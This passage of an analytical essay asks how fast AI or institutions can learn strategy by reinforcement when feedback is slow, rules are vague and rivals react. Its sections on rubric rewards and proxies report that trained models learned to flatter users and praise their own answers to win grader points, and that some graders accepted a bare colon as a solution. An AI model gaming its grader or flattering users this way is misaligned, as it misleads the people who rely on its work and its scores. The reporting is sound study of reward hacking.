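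The firm could rent a warehouse in the neighbouring country for a year instead of building a factory, and leave if sales are poor. Governments similarly give some laws an expiry date. These arrangements offer some protection from dead ends, which may be the most valuable part of a reset if the results from CRONOS are any guide. But the firm's second attempt would start under different conditions, because retailers would remember the old price and the rival would have had a year to prepare.

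When a learner cannot try each action from the same starting point, the best substitute is random assignment. A chain with 100 similar shops can pick 50 at random and try a new price there. No shop can test both prices under identical conditions, but random choice makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so the difference in their average sales estimates the effect of the new price. Education ministries can do the same with schools, and governments with districts. Running these trials in parallel raises k, the number of simultaneous attempts in the earlier formula for years of learning.

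The cost is that differences between the units blur the result. With n shops in each group and a standard deviation of σ between shops, the standard error of the comparison is

σ√(2/n)

If sales vary by 20% from shop to shop, 50 shops in each group give a standard error of 4 percentage points for the difference between the groups. The chain would probably notice a 10% change in sales but could easily miss a 2% change. It would need 800 shops in each group to reduce the standard error to 1 point. A true reset removes this source of error because both actions start from the same shop on the same day.

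More shops would not solve every problem. The average effect may be wrong for the shop beside the new motorway. Shops also affect each other, since customers travel and managers talk. A rival that sees lower prices in half the shops may cut its own everywhere. A small trial can also miss reactions that only a large change would provoke, such as a tariff imposed because the firm's imports had begun to threaten jobs.

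The method is weakest for the largest decisions. The appliance firm could divide the neighbouring country in two, sell imports in the north and buy a local maker in the south. Each group would then contain only one region, and the same rival would be watching both.

According to *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2020), a model that differs from the real environment in the effect of just one action in one state can be useless in the worst case, if nobody knows which action and state. The paper also identifies natural conditions that rule such cases out. Similarly, two districts with the same income, age and voting record may still differ in the one official whose support decides whether a policy works. Anyone who uses one district to predict the policy's effect in the other needs a reason to think that they don't differ in something so decisive.

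An institution can make exact copies of the parts of itself that run as software. A retailer can copy its stock-ordering system, run it twice from the same Monday morning under different rules, and restore it after a disaster, but the copy does not include the customers or staff. Websites can compare two designs on very large numbers of visitors, but they cannot make a visitor forget a design they have already seen.

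Survival is easier to replace than the other two functions, because the learner need not be the firm that fails. If an AI company's system advised 100 firms on entering markets and ten of them went bankrupt, the system would still exist. The AI company could train it on what went wrong if its contracts allowed it to pool the firms' data, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be difficult. Investors in start-ups already learn from failures in much this way, although the founders and employees bear part of the losses. Nobody can spread the risk like this when a single failure would harm everyone, as with the collapse of a country's currency or a nuclear war.

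## What slow feedback does to learning

Even if the kitchen-appliance firm could start again whenever it liked, it would have to wait about five years to find out whether each attempt had worked. It would therefore see very few results, and each would be hard to interpret, because the firm would have made thousands of other decisions in the meantime, any of which might explain the profit or loss.

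### Fewer lessons a year

A learner whose trials each last a quarter of a year gets four results a year. Suppose it needs a million trials. The figure is invented, but it is modest next to AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. The earlier formula for years of learning gives

1,000,000 × 0.25 / 1 = 250,000 years

if the learner works in one firm, and 25 years if it works in 10,000 firms at once.

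Even 25 years is optimistic, because all 10,000 firms have to act each quarter before any of them reports a result. The learner can therefore revise its policy only 100 times in the whole period. Data only a few minutes old markedly slowed OpenAI Five's learning.

The calculation also treats the firms as independent trials, which firms in one market are not. A recession or a rise in the price of steel affects all of them together. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' results, then n firms reveal as much about a policy's average result as

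n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent firms would. With a correlation of only 0.05, 10,000 firms are worth about 20 independent ones, and adding another 10,000 makes almost no difference.

Assigning policies to firms at random, as with the chain's shops, solves part of this problem, because a recession hits both groups and its effect largely cancels out. But the learner only finds out how the two policies compare during a recession, and it needs data from other quarters to compare them in a boom.

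The effects of competition between the firms are harder to cancel out. Suppose five of ten firms with 100 customers each cut their prices, and each gains 20 customers from the firms that did not. The price-cutters then have 120 customers each and the others 80, so a price cut appears to be worth 40 customers. But if all ten cut their prices, each still has 100 customers and earns less from every one. A learner advising all ten firms would therefore wrongly conclude from a properly randomised trial that they should all cut their prices.

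Trials in separate countries or industries interfere with each other less. But there are far fewer than 10,000 separate markets for kitchen appliances, and a strategy that works for selling kettles may not work for selling tractors.

### Which action earned the result

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions led to a result. In its mildest form, when the learner judges one decision, the others only add noise. Suppose a venture's profit is the sum of the effects of H decisions, and each independently adds the same amount of variation. The learner has to average out the variation from all the other decisions, so the number of episodes it needs grows roughly in proportion to H. A venture with 1,000 decisions would take about ten times as many episodes as one with 100.

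Barak and Edelman claim that the problem may be much worse than this. They consider a learner that receives a reward only after H steps, where every step carries some chance p of leading to a dead end. The share of attempts that avoid all the dead ends is

(1 − p)^H

which shrinks exponentially as H grows. If p is 1%, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 0.004% survive 1,000. On average, the learner would need some 23,000 attempts at the longer task to get one that reached the end.

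The same formula applied earlier to a firm that risks bankruptcy with every market entry. Here the learner can start again after each failure, but it learns almost nothing from failing. If every dead end scores zero, a run that went wrong at step 3 gets the same score as one that went wrong at step 990, and the training method has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds.

Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train at least some powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, even if people later use them for long projects.

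The arithmetic is correct but depends on strong assumptions. The reward has to come only at the end, and the learner has to start without useful skill, so it is unlikely to avoid the dead ends. The formula also assumes that the risks at different steps are independent and that one slip ruins the whole attempt.

Intermediate rewards can make a long task much easier to learn. If the learner gets a score after every 100 steps of a 1,000-step task, about 37% of its first attempts earn the first score, which is plenty to learn from. Once it can complete the first stretch reliably, a similar share of attempts reaches the end of the second, and so on. In the best case, the effort then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. OpenAI's hand-written rewards in Dota 2 helped in a similar way.

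However, these rewards need to track progress toward the actual goal. A chess program that earned points for keeping its pieces would learn not to sacrifice its queen, even when the sacrifice wins the game. Someone has to know roughly what progress looks like before they can reward it, and a firm in a new market may not know.

A competent starting policy helps just as much. If the learner begins by imitating experienced people, and this cuts its risk of failure at each step from 1% to 0.1%, then 37% of attempts survive 1,000 steps, the same share that survived 100 steps at the higher risk.

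A contributor quoted in *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, an online discussion of language models, gives a more extreme example. A model that has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right will complete the task about once in a million attempts. Sampling a million attempts would be impractical, but training might still produce a model that does the task reliably. Improvements at each step multiply, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed in 36% of attempts. Another contributor objects that if training only makes a model more reliable at steps it could sometimes do already, the gains on long tasks will eventually stop. That seems right for tasks that include a step the model can never do.

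The survival of established firms is evidence that most of their decisions carry less than a 1% risk of ruin. At 1% per decision, a firm that makes thousands of decisions a year would almost certainly go bankrupt within a year. Most business mistakes are recoverable. For example, a firm that sets its price too high can lower it next month. So the exponential claim applies best to a learner that starts with no skill, in an unforgiving task with no signs of progress before the end. An AI system that learns strategy in a company would probably start from what people already know. It would face the problem again if it tried a long plan that no person had carried out, because it would have no experience to imitate and perhaps no agreed milestones.

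### Experiments with delayed signals

The five-year wait is a length of time, but the exponential claim is about the number of decisions between an action and its reward. A firm that planted an orchard and left it alone would wait years for its result but have only one decision to credit. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the list of nine obstacles, tested delay on its own.

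The experiments used four simulated control tasks. In the simplest, the learner swings a pole upright on a moving cart. In the others, it makes a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid figure walk. Two leading algorithms trained on each task for 30,000 episodes, with five separate runs. In some versions of the tasks, actions took effect up to 20 time steps late. In others, the learner saw the state of the simulation up to 20 steps late, or received its rewards up to 100 steps late.

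Performance fell as the delays grew, but late rewards did less harm than late actions or observations. Performance didn't drop significantly until rewards were delayed by about 100 steps. The researchers explain that the algorithm can still link a late reward to the action that earned it. On the humanoid task, where this link is harder to detect, performance fell quickly.

The results make learning look easier than it would be for a firm. The learner in these experiments received a delayed reward for each step, while the firm gets one figure for five years of decisions. The harm from late observations may be the more relevant finding, since managers who set this month's prices from last quarter's sales are using outdated information about the market.

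Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also describe methods for assigning credit. One of them, RUDDER, uses completed attempts to spread the final reward over earlier steps. If the firm's expected profit jumped when a large retailer signed a contract, the method is meant to give much of the credit to the steps that led to the contract. It is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and it improved results on Atari games with long delays. It makes better use of each result, but results don't arrive any sooner, because it needs completed attempts to learn where expectations rise and fall.

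### How little a pass or fail reveals

Since about 2024, AI companies have used reinforcement learning (RL) to teach language models to reason and to carry out long tasks. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated how much information this training can provide.

Ord compares reinforcement learning with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Each token supplies at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits later in training, when the model can already guess much of the text. A model learning by reinforcement on a pass-or-fail task may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single bit, and Ord estimates that it might write more than a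 million on the hardest tasks of the time. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

Even one bit is the maximum. If the model passes with probability q, the result carries on average

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This equals 1 when q is one half and falls towards zero when the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes, because the result is then no surprise. Applied to Barak and Edelman's example, the formula gives 0.95 bits for an attempt at the 100-step task but only about 0.0007 for one at the 1,000-step task. An essay called *bits per sample* makes a similar point about training over time. If it takes as much computation to raise the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as from there to 1 in 1,000, a weak model spends most of its training in the range where results tell it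 very little. Only near the end does an attempt carry about as much information as a token of pre-training.

A model also needs much more computation to write a long attempt than to read a text of the same length, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026).

Yet the training evidently works. Ord himself cites its success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and difficult software engineering. His best guess is that reinforcement learning produces great skill at the tasks it covers but little general ability, whereas pre-training covers every subject people write about.

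Ord also gives reasons for caution about his figures. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the two kinds of training may fall short of those limits by different amounts. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty website comment may contain many useless bits, while the one bit that indicates success or failure is nearly always relevant.

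I think this last reason is the most important, and it limits what we can conclude from the ratio of a million. If skill depended only on the number of bits, reinforcement learning should have made almost no difference to these models. A model that can already try several approaches to a problem may need only a few bits to learn which one works.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare extra reinforcement learning with extra computation at the time of answering. To match the gain from 100 times more computation per answer, OpenAI typically needed 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this comparison rests on little data, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since the models compared, o1 and o3.

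For institutions, the length of the episode matters far more than the cost of computation, since five years of a firm's time costs far more than the processing. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model would learn slowly from projects that each took a month and yielded a single bit of information. The firm's market entry would yield one bit in five years.

But besides the final result, a firm gets sales figures, complaints and news of its rival every week. None of these is a reward, so a method that learns only from rewards ignores them. A learner that also tried to predict them would have much more to learn from.

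### Predicting the late result from early signs

The main remedy for slow feedback is to use some of those early signs as a *proxy*, a measurement that stands in for a later result. Doctors judge cancer drugs by tumour shrinkage, for example, because survival takes years to measure. A single proxy can mislead, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to combine several.

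The method uses two sets of data. The first is historical and records both the early measurements (S) and the late result (Y) for a large number of people, along with background facts about them (X). From it the researcher estimates the average late result for people with given early measurements and background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This forecast is the *surrogate index*. The second set comes from a new experiment in which some people receive a treatment and others do not. Only the early measurements are available so far. The researcher computes the index for everyone in the experiment, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated effect on the late result.

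In the simplest version, the index is a weighted sum. To study whether smaller classes help pupils finish school, a researcher would measure how much smaller classes raise maths and reading scores, multiply each gain by that score's weight in predicting graduation, estimated from past data, and add the two results.

The key assumption is *surrogacy*, which means that among people with the same early measurements and background, the late result doesn't depend on whether they had the treatment. This fails if the treatment also works through a route the early measurements miss. Smaller classes, for instance, might make children more persistent, which could raise their earnings without raising their test scores. Surrogacy also fails if something hidden affects both the early and the late outcome. People with a lot of free time may watch more of a streaming service this week and also stay subscribed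 for longer, so the historical data will exaggerate how much an extra hour of viewing improves retention. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such hidden causes can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention.

The method also requires *comparability*, meaning that the early measurements predict the late result in the same way in both data sets. With only these two data sets, the researcher cannot test whether the assumptions all hold.

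Athey and colleagues could test them because they had data on a programme that had finished long before. In the 1980s, California randomly assigned people on welfare to GAIN, a programme to help them find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people took part and 1,040 served as a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict this figure from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other parts of the state.

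| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment to date | Forecast of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect. Assuming that the effect so far would last gave a prediction nearly twice the real benefit, and that method needed more than 25 quarters of data to come reasonably close. The index was almost as accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

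The test is impressive, though somewhat easier than it looks. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the period being predicted had already been observed. The choice of six quarters also relied on knowing the outcome, since someone who had stopped after one would have missed most of the effect. The Riverside data failed a statistical test of comparability, though the discrepancy was only about one point at six quarters. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

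Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. For training programmes like GAIN, such an index would cut the wait from nine years to eighteen months, giving six times as many lessons a year, but building it requires waiting the full nine years at least once.

Internet companies have tested similar shortcuts more often, over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of Netflix data with actual results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the forecasts identified only 79% by one count, and 65% by another, of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching. The overall agreement is probably high in large part because many changes had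 no clear effect at either date.

An index can also help to choose actions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy that aimed to raise revenue in the first one to six months was not detectably better than the existing policy, while forecasts of 18-month revenue closely matched the real effects after the first month.

### When the learner aims at the proxy

A surrogate index forecasts well for the kinds of action that produced its data. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring actions, including ones nobody has tried, so it tends to find actions for which the index is wrong.

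Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. In the historical data, the advertisements were informative, and people who clicked often went on to buy. A learner rewarded for clicks could discover clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. By using clickbait, the learner would break the old relation between clicks and sales. Adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the problem but gives the learner another number to inflate.

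The index's errors would mislead the learner even without anything as blatant as clickbait. Suppose the true effects of possible actions and the index's errors both follow bell curves centered on zero, with the same spread. An action with a forecast gain of 10 million will then bring 5 million on average, because the index tends to overrate the actions with high forecasts. A learner that searches through more actions will find higher forecasts, and the average shortfall will grow in proportion.

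The best evidence on how often this happens is a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them thought it rare for a change to look good early and turn out harmful, or the reverse. The exceptions they listed include changes to the quality of content. When Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, the group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The opposite happened when YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered after three months and later exceeded the comparison group's.

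The specialists' confidence may not carry over to a learner that optimises a proxy. The specialists were describing changes that people had designed, usually for sensible reasons, and teams usually stop a trial early if it is going very badly. The report gives an example of what it calls "metric gaming". Past experiments might show that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without learning anything about activity on day 60.

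Companies can guard against this by still measuring the late result. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that even a few long experiments can show whether an index works, though building one from experiments alone takes many more. They also warn that an index made from one class of experiments, such as changes to notifications, may be badly wrong for another. The appliance firm could judge a familiar kind of market entry by its first-year sales and repeat orders, if these had predicted profit in past entries. If the learner proposed a kind of entry that no firm had tried, those records would be a poor guide, and the firm would have to wait the five years to find out whether the early figures predicted profit.

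## Rules that are unknown, vague or changed by the players

Even with instant restarts and quick results, the kitchen-appliance firm would lack a rulebook. Critics often call the rules of business and politics ambiguous, a word that covers several different problems. Some rules are fixed but unknown to the firm. It may not know which documents the neighbouring country's port requires, although officials there apply the same list every day. Other rules are vague. If the firm wants to sell a blender that also weighs its contents, nobody can say whether this counts as a blender or as kitchen scales, which carry a different tariff, until a customs official decides. The behaviour of the firm's rival is *responsive*, meaning that it changes because of what the firm does. The rival may have tolerated small importers for years only because they stayed small.

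### Finding out rules that stay fixed

A learner can discover a fixed rule by experiment, often with surprisingly few trials. Suppose the firm can list M rules that the port might be applying, and can design each test shipment so that the result eliminates half of the remaining candidates. It then needs about

log₂ M

shipments. With 1,000 candidates that is ten, whereas checking the candidates one at a time would take about 500 on average. The calculation assumes that the true rule is on the list and that no shipment passes or fails by luck.

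ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that tests whether AI systems can experiment in this way. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, made the games and describes their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing explains what these actions do or how to win, and the testers tell an AI model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help little. They also aimed for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine several mechanisms.

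Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that everybody did. For each level, the benchmark takes a middling performer among those who finished, such as the third best of five, and compares the number of actions that person used (h) with the number the AI used (a):

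S = (h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many scores 4%, and the testers stop it at that point. Extra credit for beating the person is limited, and later levels count for more. An AI that finished every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the person would score about 30% overall, so a score of 30% does not mean that an AI solved 30% of the games.

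Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. At the launch in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave a best result of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation's revised figures, published in April, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report, gives the newest scores, from December.

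| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

A *harness* is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses older material when the record gets long. Because of this difference, one model's score in the adapter column can't be fairly compared with another's in the standard harness column.

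Memory seems to explain most of the difference between them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar effect. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retain the model's reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings open to every customer fair, but not software built with knowledge of the benchmark.

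The standard harness is better for ranking models, but the adapter results are at least as relevant to whether an AI system can work out unknown rules at all, because a firm would let its AI adviser keep its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The model wrote out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

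In the games that the foundation describes, a level can take a person from fewer than 5 to about 50 actions. AlphaZero needed 44 million games of chess. This comparison favors the newer systems, because chess is far deeper than these puzzles and AlphaZero had no earlier training, while a language model starts with a vast amount. Still, the results show that a system with enough general skill can work out some unfamiliar rules without a huge number of trials.

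The scores may overstate Claude Opus 5's ability. Its developers were working after the format of the games became public, so they could have trained it on similar puzzles, although nobody has shown that they did. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games described by The Decoder. When one of these games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model.

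It is also unclear how much of the early failure had to do with rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on the benchmark. The foundation disagrees. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a hand-built harness, so it could evidently use the images. With the same harness, it scored 0% on another game. If perception matters more than the foundation thinks, the scores in March understated how well models could learn rules.

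Finally, the ARC-AGI-3 games are short, designed for people to finish each one within about 20 minutes. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper in which the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that AI performs badly at games it has never seen. Scores since July show that this is no longer true of small puzzles. But Togelius and colleagues would require an AI to learn any new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test that.

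The benchmark also removes most of the other barriers. The player can undo a move in some games, the game doesn't advance while the player thinks, and the player can always tell when a level is finished. The port has fixed rules too, but each test shipment takes weeks and costs money.

### Rules that an official has to settle

The tariff on the weighing blender is a different kind of problem, because there may be no answer yet to discover. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. General words have a core of plain cases, surrounded by cases where competent speakers can disagree about whether the word applies.

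Hart gives two reasons why better drafting cannot remove all such cases. Lawmakers cannot foresee every situation, so they have not fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they never considered whether to give up a little quiet so that children could drive toy cars. When someone brings a toy car, an official has to make that choice. The official's ruling creates part of the rule, whereas the port's list of documents existed before the firm sent a shipment.

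Past rulings still help a learner. From a few hundred decisions about parks, it could find that officials usually admit slow, quiet things and that some officials are stricter than others. It could then estimate the probability of each possible ruling in a new case. But suppose officials ban 60% and allow 40% of cases that look identical in the records. The best possible forecast will then be right 60% of the time, however many such records the learner has. The learner can do better only if it gets information about what else influences the officials.

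The records are also unrepresentative. Disputed rulings come mostly from the uncertain area around the core, because nobody bothers to contest clear cases such as the ban on lorries. A new object, such as a delivery robot, may also create a conflict between two aims that no earlier official had to weigh.

Philosophers disagree about how much the law leaves open. Hart first used the park example in 1958, and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same year with the case of a working army truck that veterans want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. If Fuller is right, a learner has to understand a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy. Ronald Dworkin later argued that legal principles usually supply a right answer in hard cases too. On his view, a learner that understood the principles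 could do better than one that only found patterns in past decisions, though it would still have to allow for officials who get the answer wrong.

AI is no worse off here than a human lawyer, who cannot know an undecided ruling either. An AI could become the better adviser by giving more accurate odds. Many customs authorities will also classify a product in advance, so the firm can sometimes settle the question without shipping anything, by paying a fee and waiting a few weeks.

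### When nobody has defined success

The goal can also be vague. The firm's directors may disagree about whether a venture has succeeded if it loses money but keeps a rival out of the home market. AI companies have a similar problem when they train language models to write essays or give medical advice, because no rule determines whether the result is good.

One common solution is a *rubric-based reward*. People, or a language model, write a list of criteria for a good answer and give each a weight, wᵢ. A second language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met (gᵢ = 1) or not met (gᵢ = 0), and the reward is

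r = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric for a memo about entering the market might give 3 points for estimating the rival's costs, 2 for saying when the firm should withdraw, and 1 for staying under ten pages. A short memo that estimates the costs but never mentions withdrawal would earn 4/6, or about 0.67.

Training models with rubrics works to some extent. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with questions in medicine and science. On a test of medical conversations, their best versions did up to roughly 30% better, in relative terms, than models trained with a grader that gave each answer a single overall mark. However, the test also used rubrics, so it partly measured how well the models had learned to satisfy rubrics.

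Graders are also easy to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) found that models learned to begin with a compliment to the user or to praise their own answers, and the researchers had to add criteria to penalise this. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied graders that compare an answer with a known correct one. Some accepted a "solution" that consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase.

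Hart contrasts an ordinary game that has an official scorer with an imaginary game he calls "scorer's discretion". In the ordinary game, the scorer's decision is final, but the scorer is trying to apply a rule and can get it wrong. In scorer's discretion, the score is whatever the scorer says. People who write rubrics want the ordinary game, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, so the model is in effect training for scorer's discretion.

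Rubrics also leave some vagueness, because somebody still has to judge whether a withdrawal plan is realistic. They are useful mainly because a grader can mark thousands of memos a day, and because the directors have to argue about the weights in advance. But a memo can get a high mark without leading to the good result the firm wants in five years.

Success at games with clear goals has not yet guaranteed good work on tasks like these. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models in the title, which had the highest standard-harness scores in the table above. This is one employer's standard, and a model could fall short of it for many reasons besides unclear goals.

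### When people react to the policy

So far the rules have stayed the same while the learner studied them, apart from the occasional new ruling. *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas, describes a problem that arises when the rules change. Governments were using statistical relations from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that those relations depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently once the policy changes.

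Inflation provides a simple example. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages. For years inflation has averaged 2%, and everyone expects 2%. Now and then it rises to 4% by surprise. Prices then go up faster than wages, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls to 4%. A learner that studied only past inflation and unemployment would conclude that two extra points of inflation reduce unemployment by one point.

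The government therefore decides to keep inflation at 4%. In the first year unemployment drops to 4%, as predicted. Then workers come to expect 4% inflation and ask for higher wages, so unemployment returns to 5% and the country is left with the extra inflation. The records were accurate, but they described what happens when inflation surprises people.

A short trial would mislead the government in the same way, because the first year went exactly as one would have predicted from the old data. The firm's trial year in a rented warehouse could be misleading for the same reason.

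A learner that had the whole equation and knew how people form their expectations could have predicted the failure. Lucas's critique implies that economists should look for the parts of people's behaviour that stay the same when policy changes, not that data are useless. Those parts are hard to identify in advance, and a learner may have to change the policy to find them.

### Retraining until the forecast holds

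In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in machine learning. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank charges a borrower more interest because it predicts that they will probably default, the higher payments make a default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people use the model. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's error on an example z. A model is *performatively stable* if its settings θ* satisfy

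θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

The model is already the best fit to the data its use produces, so retraining on those data would not change it.

Suppose the firm uses a forecast of its rival's kettle price to set its own price, and the rival then reacts. If the firm forecasts a price of f euros, the rival ends up charging

20 + 0.5(f − 20)

The firm first forecasts that its rival will charge 40 euros, and the rival charges 30. The firm retrains and forecasts 30, and the rival charges 25. The rival's next price is 22.50, and its price keeps falling towards 20, where the forecast is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it.

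Repeated retraining gets there because the rival's reaction is weaker than the change that caused it. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model's settings change, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the error changes with the settings and the data. For the kettle forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the rival's price moves by less than one euro for every euro of change in the forecast.

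If the reaction is stronger than that, retraining can move the model further and further away. The biologist Michael Eisen described a similar case in 2011, involving two booksellers on Amazon. The first seller's software kept its price for a textbook about flies just below the second seller's, while the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by roughly 27%, until one seller was asking more than 23 million dollars.

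A stable point may not be a good one. The firm's forecasts are perfect at 20 euros, but both companies might have earned more at 40. Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from an *optimal* one, which has the lowest error once everyone has reacted to it. The two are close together under slightly stronger conditions. A learner that looks for the optimal model directly has to know how the data change with the settings, and it may need to deploy several models to find out.

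The theorem requires a smooth, bowl-shaped error, which large neural networks do not have. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. That is reasonable for a crowd of borrowers responding to an interest rate, but a rival that remembers the last price war, or is training its own AI, may respond differently the second time.

### Rivals who are learning too

AlphaZero learned against an opponent that improved as fast as it did, so an adapting opponent does not by itself make learning impossible. But in a two-player, zero-sum game such as chess, each player has a best result that they can guarantee against any opponent, which gives training a fixed target. A market with several firms is not zero-sum and has no comparable target, because a firm's best plan depends on what the others come to expect of one another. Some games also lack such a target, because their rules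 are exact but do not determine how people will play.

If success in business is relative to rivals who use the same AI, as Narayanan argues, progress is also hard to measure. Cotra gave him the example of Steve Newman's proposal to measure AI's progress by the share of live problems it solves on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Once AI can solve a type of problem, people will use it for all problems of that type, leaving only the problems it cannot solve. The measure could therefore stay low while the AI became much more useful.

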